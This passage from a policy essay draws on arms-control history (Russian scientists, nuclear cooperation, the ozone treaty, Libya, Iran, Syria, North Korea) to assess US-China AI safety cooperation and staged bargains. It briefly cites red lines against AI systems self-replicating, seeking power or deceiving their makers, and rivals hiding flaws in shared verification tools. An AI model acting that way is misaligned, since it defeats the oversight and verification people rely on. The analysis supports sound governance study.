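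With about 300 scientists in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Selection might explain some of it, because scientists who apply for Western money may already have Western friends, good English and better prospects at home. But a conference paper on the survey, also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, found that grants from Russian sources did not reduce the willingness to leave. If the gap arose only because grants went to the most successful scientists, Russian grants should have shown some effect too. Western donors may still have picked people who were friendlier to the West.

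The survey also missed the scientists who mattered most, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused the researchers access to its institutes. They instead surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. Those who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others, which makes the gap slightly less worrying. The State Department's science-centre programme funded the survey, which was evaluating the programme's grants, and Ball worked at an American weapons laboratory.

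Saying that one would consider a job abroad is also much easier than taking it. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders or handymen. But Igor Domaradskij, a former director in the Soviet biological weapons programme, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 because he was desperate for work, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. About 300 of the programme's former scientists had left for the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of seeking biological weapons.

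Grants also can't stop every leak. The National Academies warned that one or two spies could do great damage, and that hostile governments could get information from travelling scientists or over the internet. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described foreigners who came to Russia to learn, including Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed their course in 1998 on security grounds.

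The survey supports only the conclusion that modest grants can probably make poorly paid experts less willing to work for dangerous employers. Leading AI researchers are among the best-paid scientists in the world, so a foreign research grant would have much less influence on them. In Russia, the grants changed the choices of individual scientists, but Ball and Gerber did not study whether the grants also made the government more willing to accept limits.

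### When help builds capability

The main objection to sharing safety expertise is that the recipient may use it to build something dangerous. Political scientists have debated this objection most thoroughly in the case of civilian nuclear power.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received more of this help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Training and equipment for a reactor also provide some of the skills needed for a bomb, so the help makes a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to succeed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States.

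Nicholas Miller was more optimistic in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepted that nuclear energy makes a country more technically able to build a bomb, but found that countries with energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek one. He gave two political reasons: foreign intelligence agencies watch such countries more closely, and a country that relies on foreign fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions.

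The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of cooperation agreements, including those on research reactors and training, while Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity. A country can learn useful skills from a small research reactor without becoming dependent on anyone, whereas a power plant that needs foreign fuel for forty years gives the supplier leverage. Selection also complicates Fuhrmann's result, because a government already thinking about a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help. He tried to account for this statistically, but nobody can directly observe a government's intentions.

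Most AI safety help resembles the training more than the power plant. An engineer who learns a better way to control a model keeps that knowledge when cooperation ends, whereas a power plant's supplier can withhold fuel. Renting computing power to a foreign laboratory is closer to Miller's case, because the supplier can cut off access. For AI, governments therefore need to look at exactly what the experts would exchange.

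### Which AI safety topics are safer to share

For each of four areas of AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation would advance the most capable AI systems in general, help the rival catch up or move ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. Their ratings range from minimal to moderate.

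| Area | Advances AI capabilities overall | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
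| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures for developing AI safely. They include company safety frameworks, a shared definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Experts who write a protocol mostly record what everyone involved already knows, so they have little to give away. Bucknall and colleagues also count joint reviews of the science as protocols, such as the 2024 interim report on AI safety, which involved thirty countries, including the United States and China. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries, although the researchers consider Chinese abuse of the process to be the exception.

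Verification methods let one party confirm another's claim, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. Such checks are less risky than an open-ended investigation because the parties can decide beforehand what to check. For example, members of the Open Skies Treaty allowed only certified cameras with a fixed resolution on observation flights. Still, developing a checking device for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security. A rival could also build a hidden flaw into a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools openly and paying outsiders who find weaknesses.

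Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, carry more risk, because the techniques that draw out a model's abilities can also strengthen it. For example, when researchers told language models to think step by step, performance improved on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. Tests for help with biological weapons or cyber attacks may also rely on secret knowledge. Rivals could more safely compare tests for false or biased answers, or study why test results are unreliable. The risks of an official US-China exchange on model testing would therefore depend heavily on which tests it covered.

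Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use. A partner could tamper with a computing cluster shared for safety research or use it to train a dangerous model, though sharing the cluster also makes secret misuse easier to notice. General testing software is much less sensitive, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses the British institute's software.

These ratings are informed guesses, because rivals haven't yet cooperated officially often enough for anyone to measure the damage. Bucknall and colleagues also assessed only the risks and left the benefits for later research. Protocols score best partly because the participants exchange so little, which means a government that chose topics by this table alone might pick those it would learn least from. Verification looks like a better choice, because each side has to trust the instruments before it will accept their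 readings, as in 1988, and neither can build that trust alone.

RAND is more cautious and would avoid most technical subjects with China. It gives three ways in which safety work can leak into capability:

- Developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, to teach obedience to the Chinese Communist Party as easily as respect for freedom.
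- A test of whether a model can help with hacking can also serve to train it in hacking.
- Research into how models work internally has sometimes inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips.

RAND also worries that if Chinese AI became more reliable, China's armed forces might put it to more dangerous uses while it was still prone to failure. American officials feared a similar effect in Pakistan.

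RAND therefore recommends talks on risk management, incident reporting, the thresholds at which a model's abilities become alarming, and how to run a safety institute. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it. RAND also argues for starting early, because American and Soviet experts had built on previous contact when they shared the nuclear locks. The meetings don't need an ambitious goal at first.

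RAND argues that even if China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to protect unpublished methods, but a poor reason to avoid discussing published work, which Chinese researchers can already read. Keeping officials apart also doesn't stop scientists from collaborating. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers.

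The two proposals agree on protocols and incident reporting, and a cautious government could start there. They differ on verification, where RAND's warning about technical secrets seems too broad. Experts from both sides could develop a verification method on old chips and small, published models before either government allowed its use on a valuable system.

### Unofficial dialogues on AI

Scientists and former officials from China and the West also meet without any power to commit their governments. Diplomats call these meetings track II, to distinguish them from official negotiations. The best-known series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants have included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Its meetings took place near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai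 in July 2025.

In Beijing the participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber attacks or deceive their makers. In Venice they called for governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, for developers to show that their most capable models are safe, and for more research on verification. In Shanghai they asked for red lines that outsiders could check.

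These statements are more specific than most of what governments have signed. They show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on which dangers are the worst, and they gave officials language to borrow. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the Seoul ministers warned about some of the same behaviour, including deception and unauthorised copying. But these ideas were already common among AI safety researchers, so the ministers may have taken them from elsewhere. No government has accepted the Beijing red lines as binding limits.

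The agreement is also less surprising than it looks, because people who go to such meetings are usually worried about AI already. Treaty membership has the same kind of selection effect. A Chinese general who thinks safety rules are an American trick is unlikely to attend, as is an American official who wants to win the race no matter what. The supporters of cooperation also overlap. Bengio co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, and Saad Siddiqui, one of its two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.

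A separate dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing has covered military AI since 2019, including its use with nuclear weapons. It may have helped prepare the statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima. If so, its participants worked out in advance something both governments could accept, much as the seismologists had done.

### Governments that do not want to commit

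No case here shows that shared expertise made an unwilling government accept a limit. Soviet leaders wanted control over their own warheads, and post-Soviet governments wanted money and help to secure theirs. By 1988 both superpowers were looking for a way to settle their dispute over nuclear test yields.

The best argument for a larger effect comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traced how Soviet scientists who knew American colleagues argued for restraint at home. Because power in Moscow was so concentrated, a scientist with access to the leader could change policy quickly. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov advised Gorbachev, who stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and did not resume them for a year and a half. Chinese scientists with access to the leadership might have a similar influence on AI policy. But they would need a leader who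 was ready to listen, as Velikhov's ideas had much less effect before Gorbachev came to power.

The same pause shows how little experts can do when a government has decided against what they propose. In 1986 Velikhov and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Their access weakened the long-standing American objection that a test ban could not be verified. The Reagan administration still refused to join the pause. It argued that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, an argument that did not depend on how well Soviet tests could be monitored.

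## Bargains that pay for compliance in stages

A government that scientists can't persuade may still accept a limit if it gets something in return. But going first is risky for both sides. A distrusted state may take the money and carry on as before, and the other side may never deliver the reward once the state has acted.

Conditional engagement deals with this by dividing the exchange into stages:

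1. The state declares what it has, which gives everyone a baseline.
2. It performs a first limited act, such as closing one plant.
3. Inspectors confirm that it has done so.
4. The other side releases a benefit of similar value.
5. They repeat the exchange, often with larger acts and larger benefits.
6. If the state breaks its word, the benefits stop and the old penalties return.

### Why the stages are small

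The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that two parties who can't trust each other with a large exchange may manage a series of small ones. Suppose a state agrees to close its weapons plants, and a rival, to whom the closures are worth 15, promises to pay 10 for them. If the state closes every plant at once, the rival has what it wanted and can keep its 10.

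If the two sides instead divide the deal into ten stages, each closure is worth 1.5 to the rival and each payment is 1. After the first closure, the rival could save 1 by refusing to pay, but it would lose a net gain of 0.5 from each of the other nine stages, or 4.5 in all, so it pays. The state risks only a tenth of its plants before learning whether the rival will pay.

The arrangement weakens towards the end. After the ninth closure, the rival saves 1 by refusing to pay and loses only 0.5. A state that foresees this won't make the ninth closure, which gives the rival no reason to pay for the eighth. In theory the whole bargain can unravel back to the beginning. The parties can prevent this if something valuable, such as trade, continues after the last stage. In the example, it has to be worth more than 1 to the rival.

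Some concessions also can't be divided into stages of equal value. According to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification*, Iran's most highly enriched uranium would in theory be enough for about ten bombs. If Iran gave up nine tenths of it, it could still build one, so it would be by far the hardest to get Iran to give up the last tenth.

### Russia and the ozone treaty

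The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and using the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 1 January 1996, with a few exceptions. In October 1994 Russia began to warn the other parties that it would miss the deadline, and in May 1995 it repeated the warning in a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, explained that Russia had kept within its limits until then only because its industry had collapsed. Russia wanted up to five more years, foreign money and no new restrictions on its exports. It also argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the treaty, although Russia itself had ratified the stricter rules of 1990.

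A committee of ten governments handled compliance under the treaty. It treated the joint statement as a voluntary admission, so no other government had to bring an accusation.

In December 1995 the parties refused to extend the deadline formally but accepted that Russia would miss it. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* let Russia keep selling the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it ensured that nobody resold them. The parties also recommended foreign aid, on condition that Russia settled any questions about its reports and conduct with the committee. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The treaty's secretariat replied that, by established practice, a single objection did not prevent a consensus. If Russia had been able to block the decision, it could have kept out any condition it disliked.

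The wording on exports was so vague that Werksman doubted whether it banned anything, and he expected the money to matter more. Most of the money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, which planned to spend $60 million in three instalments. The GEF approved the second instalment on the condition that the ozone secretariat first confirm that Russia had satisfactorily answered the committee's questions.

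In 1998 the parties added dated targets. *Decision X/26*, from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, noted that Russia's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most important group of these chemicals, had fallen from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, with tonnes weighted by damage to ozone. Russia promised to cut consumption below 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and end production by June 2000. As long as it kept to the schedule, the other parties would treat it as a party in good standing and the aid would continue. If it fell behind, they would consider stopping its trade in the chemicals.

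Russia missed the targets. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals doubled, from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). The bank, which ran the projects, had realised early on that factories would not switch to substitutes while cheap CFCs were on sale, and that producers would keep making CFCs unless they were paid to stop. It therefore raised money from ten governments and the GEF to close the plants. Seven companies shared $17.3 million, and edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that they received it only after the bank had confirmation that the plants had closed. The bank planned to monitor them for another five years.

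Russia's production ended in December 2000, almost five years late. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*, the parties recorded that Russia had missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but also commended its efforts. Cutting off aid at the first missed target would have ended it shortly before the plants closed. This patience suited a state that was slow and short of money, but a state that was deliberately stalling could have exploited it.

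How much the aid achieved is uncertain. The treaty's own technical advisers observed that doing nothing might end the use of these chemicals sooner, by bankrupting the companies that depended on them. The aid probably made the phase-out more orderly, with fewer lost jobs, and made the plants much harder to reopen. The World Bank, judging its own project, called the outcome satisfactory but rated the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory. The government had contributed no money, and its environmental agencies had largely withdrawn from the work.

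The bank's experience with individual companies also suggests that it matters whether payment comes before or after compliance. A maker of medical sprays accepted new equipment but kept using a banned propellant, and the bank could only argue afterwards that part of the grant should be recovered. The bank paid the producers after they had closed and had no such trouble with them.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

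China also agreed in 1999 to stop making CFCs in return for $150 million, to be paid in stages by the ozone treaty's fund for developing countries. China reported that it closed its last ordinary production lines in 2007, ahead of schedule.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, were falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Differences between measuring stations suggested that the additional emissions came from eastern Asia.

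The following year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded higher peaks of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China. The researchers used weather models to trace the air back from the stations, and found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained 40 to 60% of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest because many other parts of the world had no stations close enough.

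Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told it that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies, closed some illegal workshops and tightened its monitoring. It said it had found only small quantities, which could not explain the emissions the scientists had measured.

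Two papers in 2021 reported that CFC-11 emissions had fallen again. Montzka and colleagues found that annual global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the increase. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes since 2014–2017. They also found that two related chemicals that escape during CFC-11 production had declined a year or two earlier, so production may have started to fall in 2017, before the first paper on the increase came out. Publicity and the inspections probably sped up the decline, but China was already running a broad campaign against polluting factories.

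Nobody has shown that the Chinese government ordered or approved the production, and the parties never formally found China in breach. The companies that cheated had not received the payments to close, and many were too small for anyone in Beijing to notice. A staged bargain with a government does little to restrain companies the government doesn't control, which would be a serious problem in AI. Outsiders could detect the ozone treaty violation by sampling the air, without China's permission. This was a great advantage, but the first paper still appeared about five years after emissions began to rise.

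### Libya's disarmament

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had been under American sanctions since the 1980s. The UN had imposed its own in 1992 because of the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, but suspended them in 1999 and lifted them in September 2003. Since the late 1990s Libya had been secretly buying uranium-enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan.

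Libya's rewards followed its actions closely. In January 2004 American aircraft flew out centrifuge parts and uranium compounds, and in February the United States lifted its travel ban. A ship collected most of the remaining equipment in March, and the United States lifted most trade sanctions in April and released frozen assets in September. It restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

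Libya had used the same method to protect itself in the Lockerbie settlement. It agreed to pay each victim's family up to $10 million in three parts: $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its terrorism list. This gave the families a reason to want the American government to lift its sanctions and take Libya off the list.

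People who worked on the case disagree about why Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, gave in:

- Officials in George W. Bush's administration credited the invasion of Iraq. Libya approached British intelligence in March 2003, days before the invasion began, and the Italian prime minister's office later said that Gaddafi had admitted to being afraid.
- Martin Indyk, who had negotiated with Libya for the Clinton administration, pointed out that it had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999. By his account, sanctions and economic trouble had made Gaddafi want a deal long before the war.
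- Flynt Leverett, a former official under Bush, thought that the decisive step was an explicit American and British offer to lift sanctions in return for verified disarmament.

The capture of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003 complicates all three accounts. Libya was already negotiating, but it had not yet let British and American experts in. It did so within weeks of the capture, which had made the programme's existence hard to deny.

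Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock weighed these explanations in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2006) and concluded that force mattered less than the Bush administration claimed. They found that the pressure worked because the United States and Britain limited their demands to Libya's policies and offered something in return. That seems right, although we can't separate causes that all acted in the same year by studying one case. Libya also gave up less than it seemed to, because it had struggled to assemble the equipment it had bought and was years from a bomb.

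Libya's compliance with the 2003 disarmament agreement was good but incomplete. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared chemical weapons that he had hidden from inspectors. Rebels had killed him after months of NATO air strikes. NATO intervened under a UN mandate because his forces were attacking their own people, and the agreement did not protect him from the consequences of those attacks. But North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the agreement had been a trick to weaken Libya before an invasion. A ruler considering a similar offer may care more about Gaddafi's fate than about NATO's reasons for intervening.

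### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran's bargain was more elaborate and began with a trial, an interim agreement reached in November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and began to dilute or convert its stock enriched to 20%. (Reactors usually need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs about 90%.) In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money in instalments, some of them only after inspectors had confirmed its progress.

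Iran then reached the full agreement in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and stored them under seal. It also filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete and shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that these steps increased the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

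The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the declared sites continuously and could ask to visit others. In January 2016 it confirmed that Iran had done what was required, and most of the nuclear sanctions ended the same day. Critics complained that this gave Iran most of the reward at once, while some of the limits on Iran would expire after ten or fifteen years.

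The negotiators' answer was a procedure known as snapback. If a party complained that Iran was in serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return unless the UN Security Council voted within thirty days to continue the relief. Britain or France could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the continuation, and Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran.

Iran had no comparable protection. President Trump left the agreement in May 2018, objecting to its expiry dates and the lack of limits on missiles, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. The United States restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so most of them left Iran. The European governments wanted to honor the agreement, but the payment channel they set up to avoid American sanctions completed only one transaction.

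Iran kept to the limits for another year. From May 2019 it broke them one at a time, usually with sixty days' notice, and said it would return to them if it got its benefits back. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and had reduced inspectors' access. Talks to revive the deal failed in 2022.

Supporters of the deal see this as proof that Iran complied for as long as it was rewarded. Critics reply that Iran was only waiting for the limits to expire. The record fits both views, because the United States withdrew from the deal in its third year. But Iran still had its centrifuges and engineers, and the speed with which it rebuilt its programme shows how much of its concession was reversible.

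### Iran after the strikes

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that year, but Iran did not admit them to the bombed ones. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure in August, and UN sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China said the move had no legal force.

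By February 2026 Iran and the United States were negotiating again. Report's *Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium* (2026) quoted Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, as saying that Iran would turn all its enriched uranium into fuel and give inspectors access. An Iranian official had earlier said the country would keep enriching uranium. The article appeared on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran. The strikes of June 2025 had also come between rounds of talks.

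In June 2026 the United States and Iran had a memorandum ready to sign. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. According to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026), the dilution would take place in Iran under IAEA supervision, and the two sides would have sixty days to negotiate a final agreement. The larger rewards, including a proposed $300 billion reconstruction fund, depended on the final agreement.

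This was a sensible first stage in principle because either side could undo its part. Washington could withdraw a waiver, and Iran could enrich its uranium again, although that would take time. But the exchange needed a baseline, and by November nobody outside Iran could supply one. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency could not establish where the 440.9 kilograms were or what state they were in. It had lacked reliable information about the stock for more than a year. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

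Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the agency about on 12 June 2025. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, relays a Reuters report that the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has proposed "gradual measures" to bring the inspectors back. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and has accused its enemies of using inspections as cover for military strikes. Even if the accusation is false, a government that expects to be bombed has a strong reason not to reveal where its uranium is. The first stage would probably have to include some protection from attack that Iran believes in.

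Diplomatic signals in mid-November were contradictory. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relayed a claim by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67% and release $6–9 billion of frozen funds in return for dilution and renewed inspections. Three days later Trump suggested that no deal was needed, and The Business Times judged new talks increasingly unlikely.

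### Making the reward believable

A staged reward, such as sanctions relief, works only if the distrusted state believes the reward will last. In March 2015, during the Iran talks, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a harder version of this problem, in which the United States may develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states. A rival that fears this might attack first, so the United States would want to promise in advance not to use its AI that way. They identify two reasons a rival would doubt the promise. First, a government may keep its word when it needs other countries and break it once it has become far stronger. Second, its intentions can change, through an election or through the experience of power.

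The usual ways of making a promise credible work badly here. A president can publicly stake the country's reputation on a promise, but a state with overwhelming power would have little to fear from foreign disapproval, and American voters might not mind a broken promise. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work either, because an aggressive government would spend it too, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack.

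Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that a government loses if it breaks a commitment. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and that a country with very powerful AI might take the chips back by force. They also consider building AI systems that refuse to help with such attacks, but a rival would have to be sure that there were no other, secret systems.

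They are more hopeful about a less extreme case, in which rivals doubt that AI will ever bring such power or that the United States would misuse it. Partial reassurance could then be enough to stop rivals from attacking. Several weak measures together might provide this reassurance, such as regular talks, written rules on how the government uses AI, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to go to war.

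A promise to keep supplying chips or lifting sanctions is much easier to make credible, because the stronger side gains less by breaking it. Deposits held by a third party have worked before. In January 1981 the United States transferred about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money was released when Algeria confirmed that Iran had freed its 52 American hostages. But the holder has to be independent. In 2023 the United States allowed $6 billion of Iranian money to move to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American officials said that they and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money.

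Two other protections follow from these cases. Congress could write the reward into law, which would make it harder for a new president to cancel, although Congress could later repeal the law. The parties could also make their concessions equally reversible. Libya sent its equipment to Tennessee and afterwards had nothing to withhold. Iran kept its centrifuges under seal and could retaliate, which gave Washington a reason to stay in the deal, though not a strong enough one to prevent its withdrawal in 2018. However, a state that can reverse its concessions can also use that ability to cheat.

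### Which AI benefits can be staged

A supplier can divide almost any benefit into parts. Far fewer can be recovered once the other side has them.

| Benefit | How to deliver it in stages | What the supplier can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access to AI chips | A quota each month, which the supplier can cancel within hours | Models already trained and downloaded |
| Chips | Small batches | Every chip delivered, unless it has a lock that still works |
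| Help with safety testing | Tests that visiting experts run on request | The methods that local staff have learned |
| Safety software | Updates and support | Copies already handed over |
| Warnings of AI incidents | Access to an alert service | Warnings already sent |
| A model's weights | Hardly possible, since one copy is enough | Everything |

Cloud access is the reward best suited to a staged bargain, because the recipient depends on continued supply. It also lets the supplier see roughly how much computing the customer uses. But a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training with next month's quota, so the supplier would have to limit total use as well as monthly use. Chips are less suitable because a batch remains useful for several years, so a state could comply until the last delivery and then stop. American officials already disagree about which chips to sell to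 China.

Under a first AI bargain, a state might declare its largest data centres and let inspectors visit two of them in return for three months of cloud access. The next stage could cover reports on its largest training runs. The stages would have to be short. Russia had five extra years to close its CFC plants, but a state that fell five years behind on an AI commitment could build several generations of dangerous systems in that time.

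Basic safety help makes a poor reward for compliance because withholding it could also harm the supplier. If a supplier kept quiet about a flaw to punish a breach, the other country's AI could disrupt a power grid or misread a missile warning. The United States shared the basic designs of its nuclear locks with Moscow for a similar reason.

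## Catching and answering violations inside and outside an agreement

A supplier in a staged bargain can withhold the next instalment only if it notices that the other side has broken the terms. Isolation could make breaches harder to notice, because inspectors normally enter a country under an agreement that its government has accepted. It also removes some of the milder penalties, such as suspending a government's vote, because they apply only to members. But a government inside an agreement can also cheat while appearing respectable.

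Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member of the treaty that bans them. North Korea violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a member, then withdrew from it and tested nuclear weapons.

### Syria inside the Chemical Weapons Convention

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed disarmament instead, and within a month Bashar al-Assad's government had agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The UN Security Council made the plan binding and threatened further measures if Syria failed to comply.

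Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, more than the roughly 1,000 tonnes American and Russian officials had expected. The last of the chemicals left the country by ship in June 2014, during the civil war. An American vessel neutralised the most dangerous 600 tonnes or so at sea that summer, and contractors in several countries had destroyed the rest by January 2016.

But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists kept returning to Damascus with questions, and some of their samples contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared. By late 2024 they had raised 26 issues and closed only seven. Meanwhile, Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. They dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no disarmament programme can remove from a country, and in April 2017 they attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

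At first the OPCW had authority to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not to say who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN team to assign blame, and the team held the Syrian government responsible for four attacks. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017. Russia had no veto among the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who then voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame itself. By January 2023 OPCW investigators had attributed five more attacks to the Syrian air force.

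In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, sit on its council and hold office, which they had never done to a member before. Syria kept all its duties, including admitting inspectors. The last of the nine chemical attacks that investigators had blamed on the government by 2023 took place in Douma in April 2018, three years before the suspension, so the suspension can't have stopped them. American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 may have had more effect, but by mid-2018 the government had also recaptured most of the rebel areas around Damascus and had less reason to use gas.

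Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited OPCW inspectors in. The OPCW said more than a hundred sites might have been part of the weapons programme, compared with the 27 Assad's government had declared. Inspectors may rule some of these out, but Assad had probably hidden a good deal for eleven years, and the inspectors could not prove how much while he was in power.

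The convention helped remove most of a large arsenal and produced a public record of who had carried out the attacks, but it did not stop them. It deserves only part of the credit for the disarmament, because Assad joined out of fear of American bombing.

### North Korea inside and outside the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It claimed to have separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed what looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. When the IAEA demanded access to these sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but changed its mind a day before the withdrawal took effect.

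In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but that October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea froze the reactor, its plutonium extraction plant and the construction of two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors less suited to bomb-making, and North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running.

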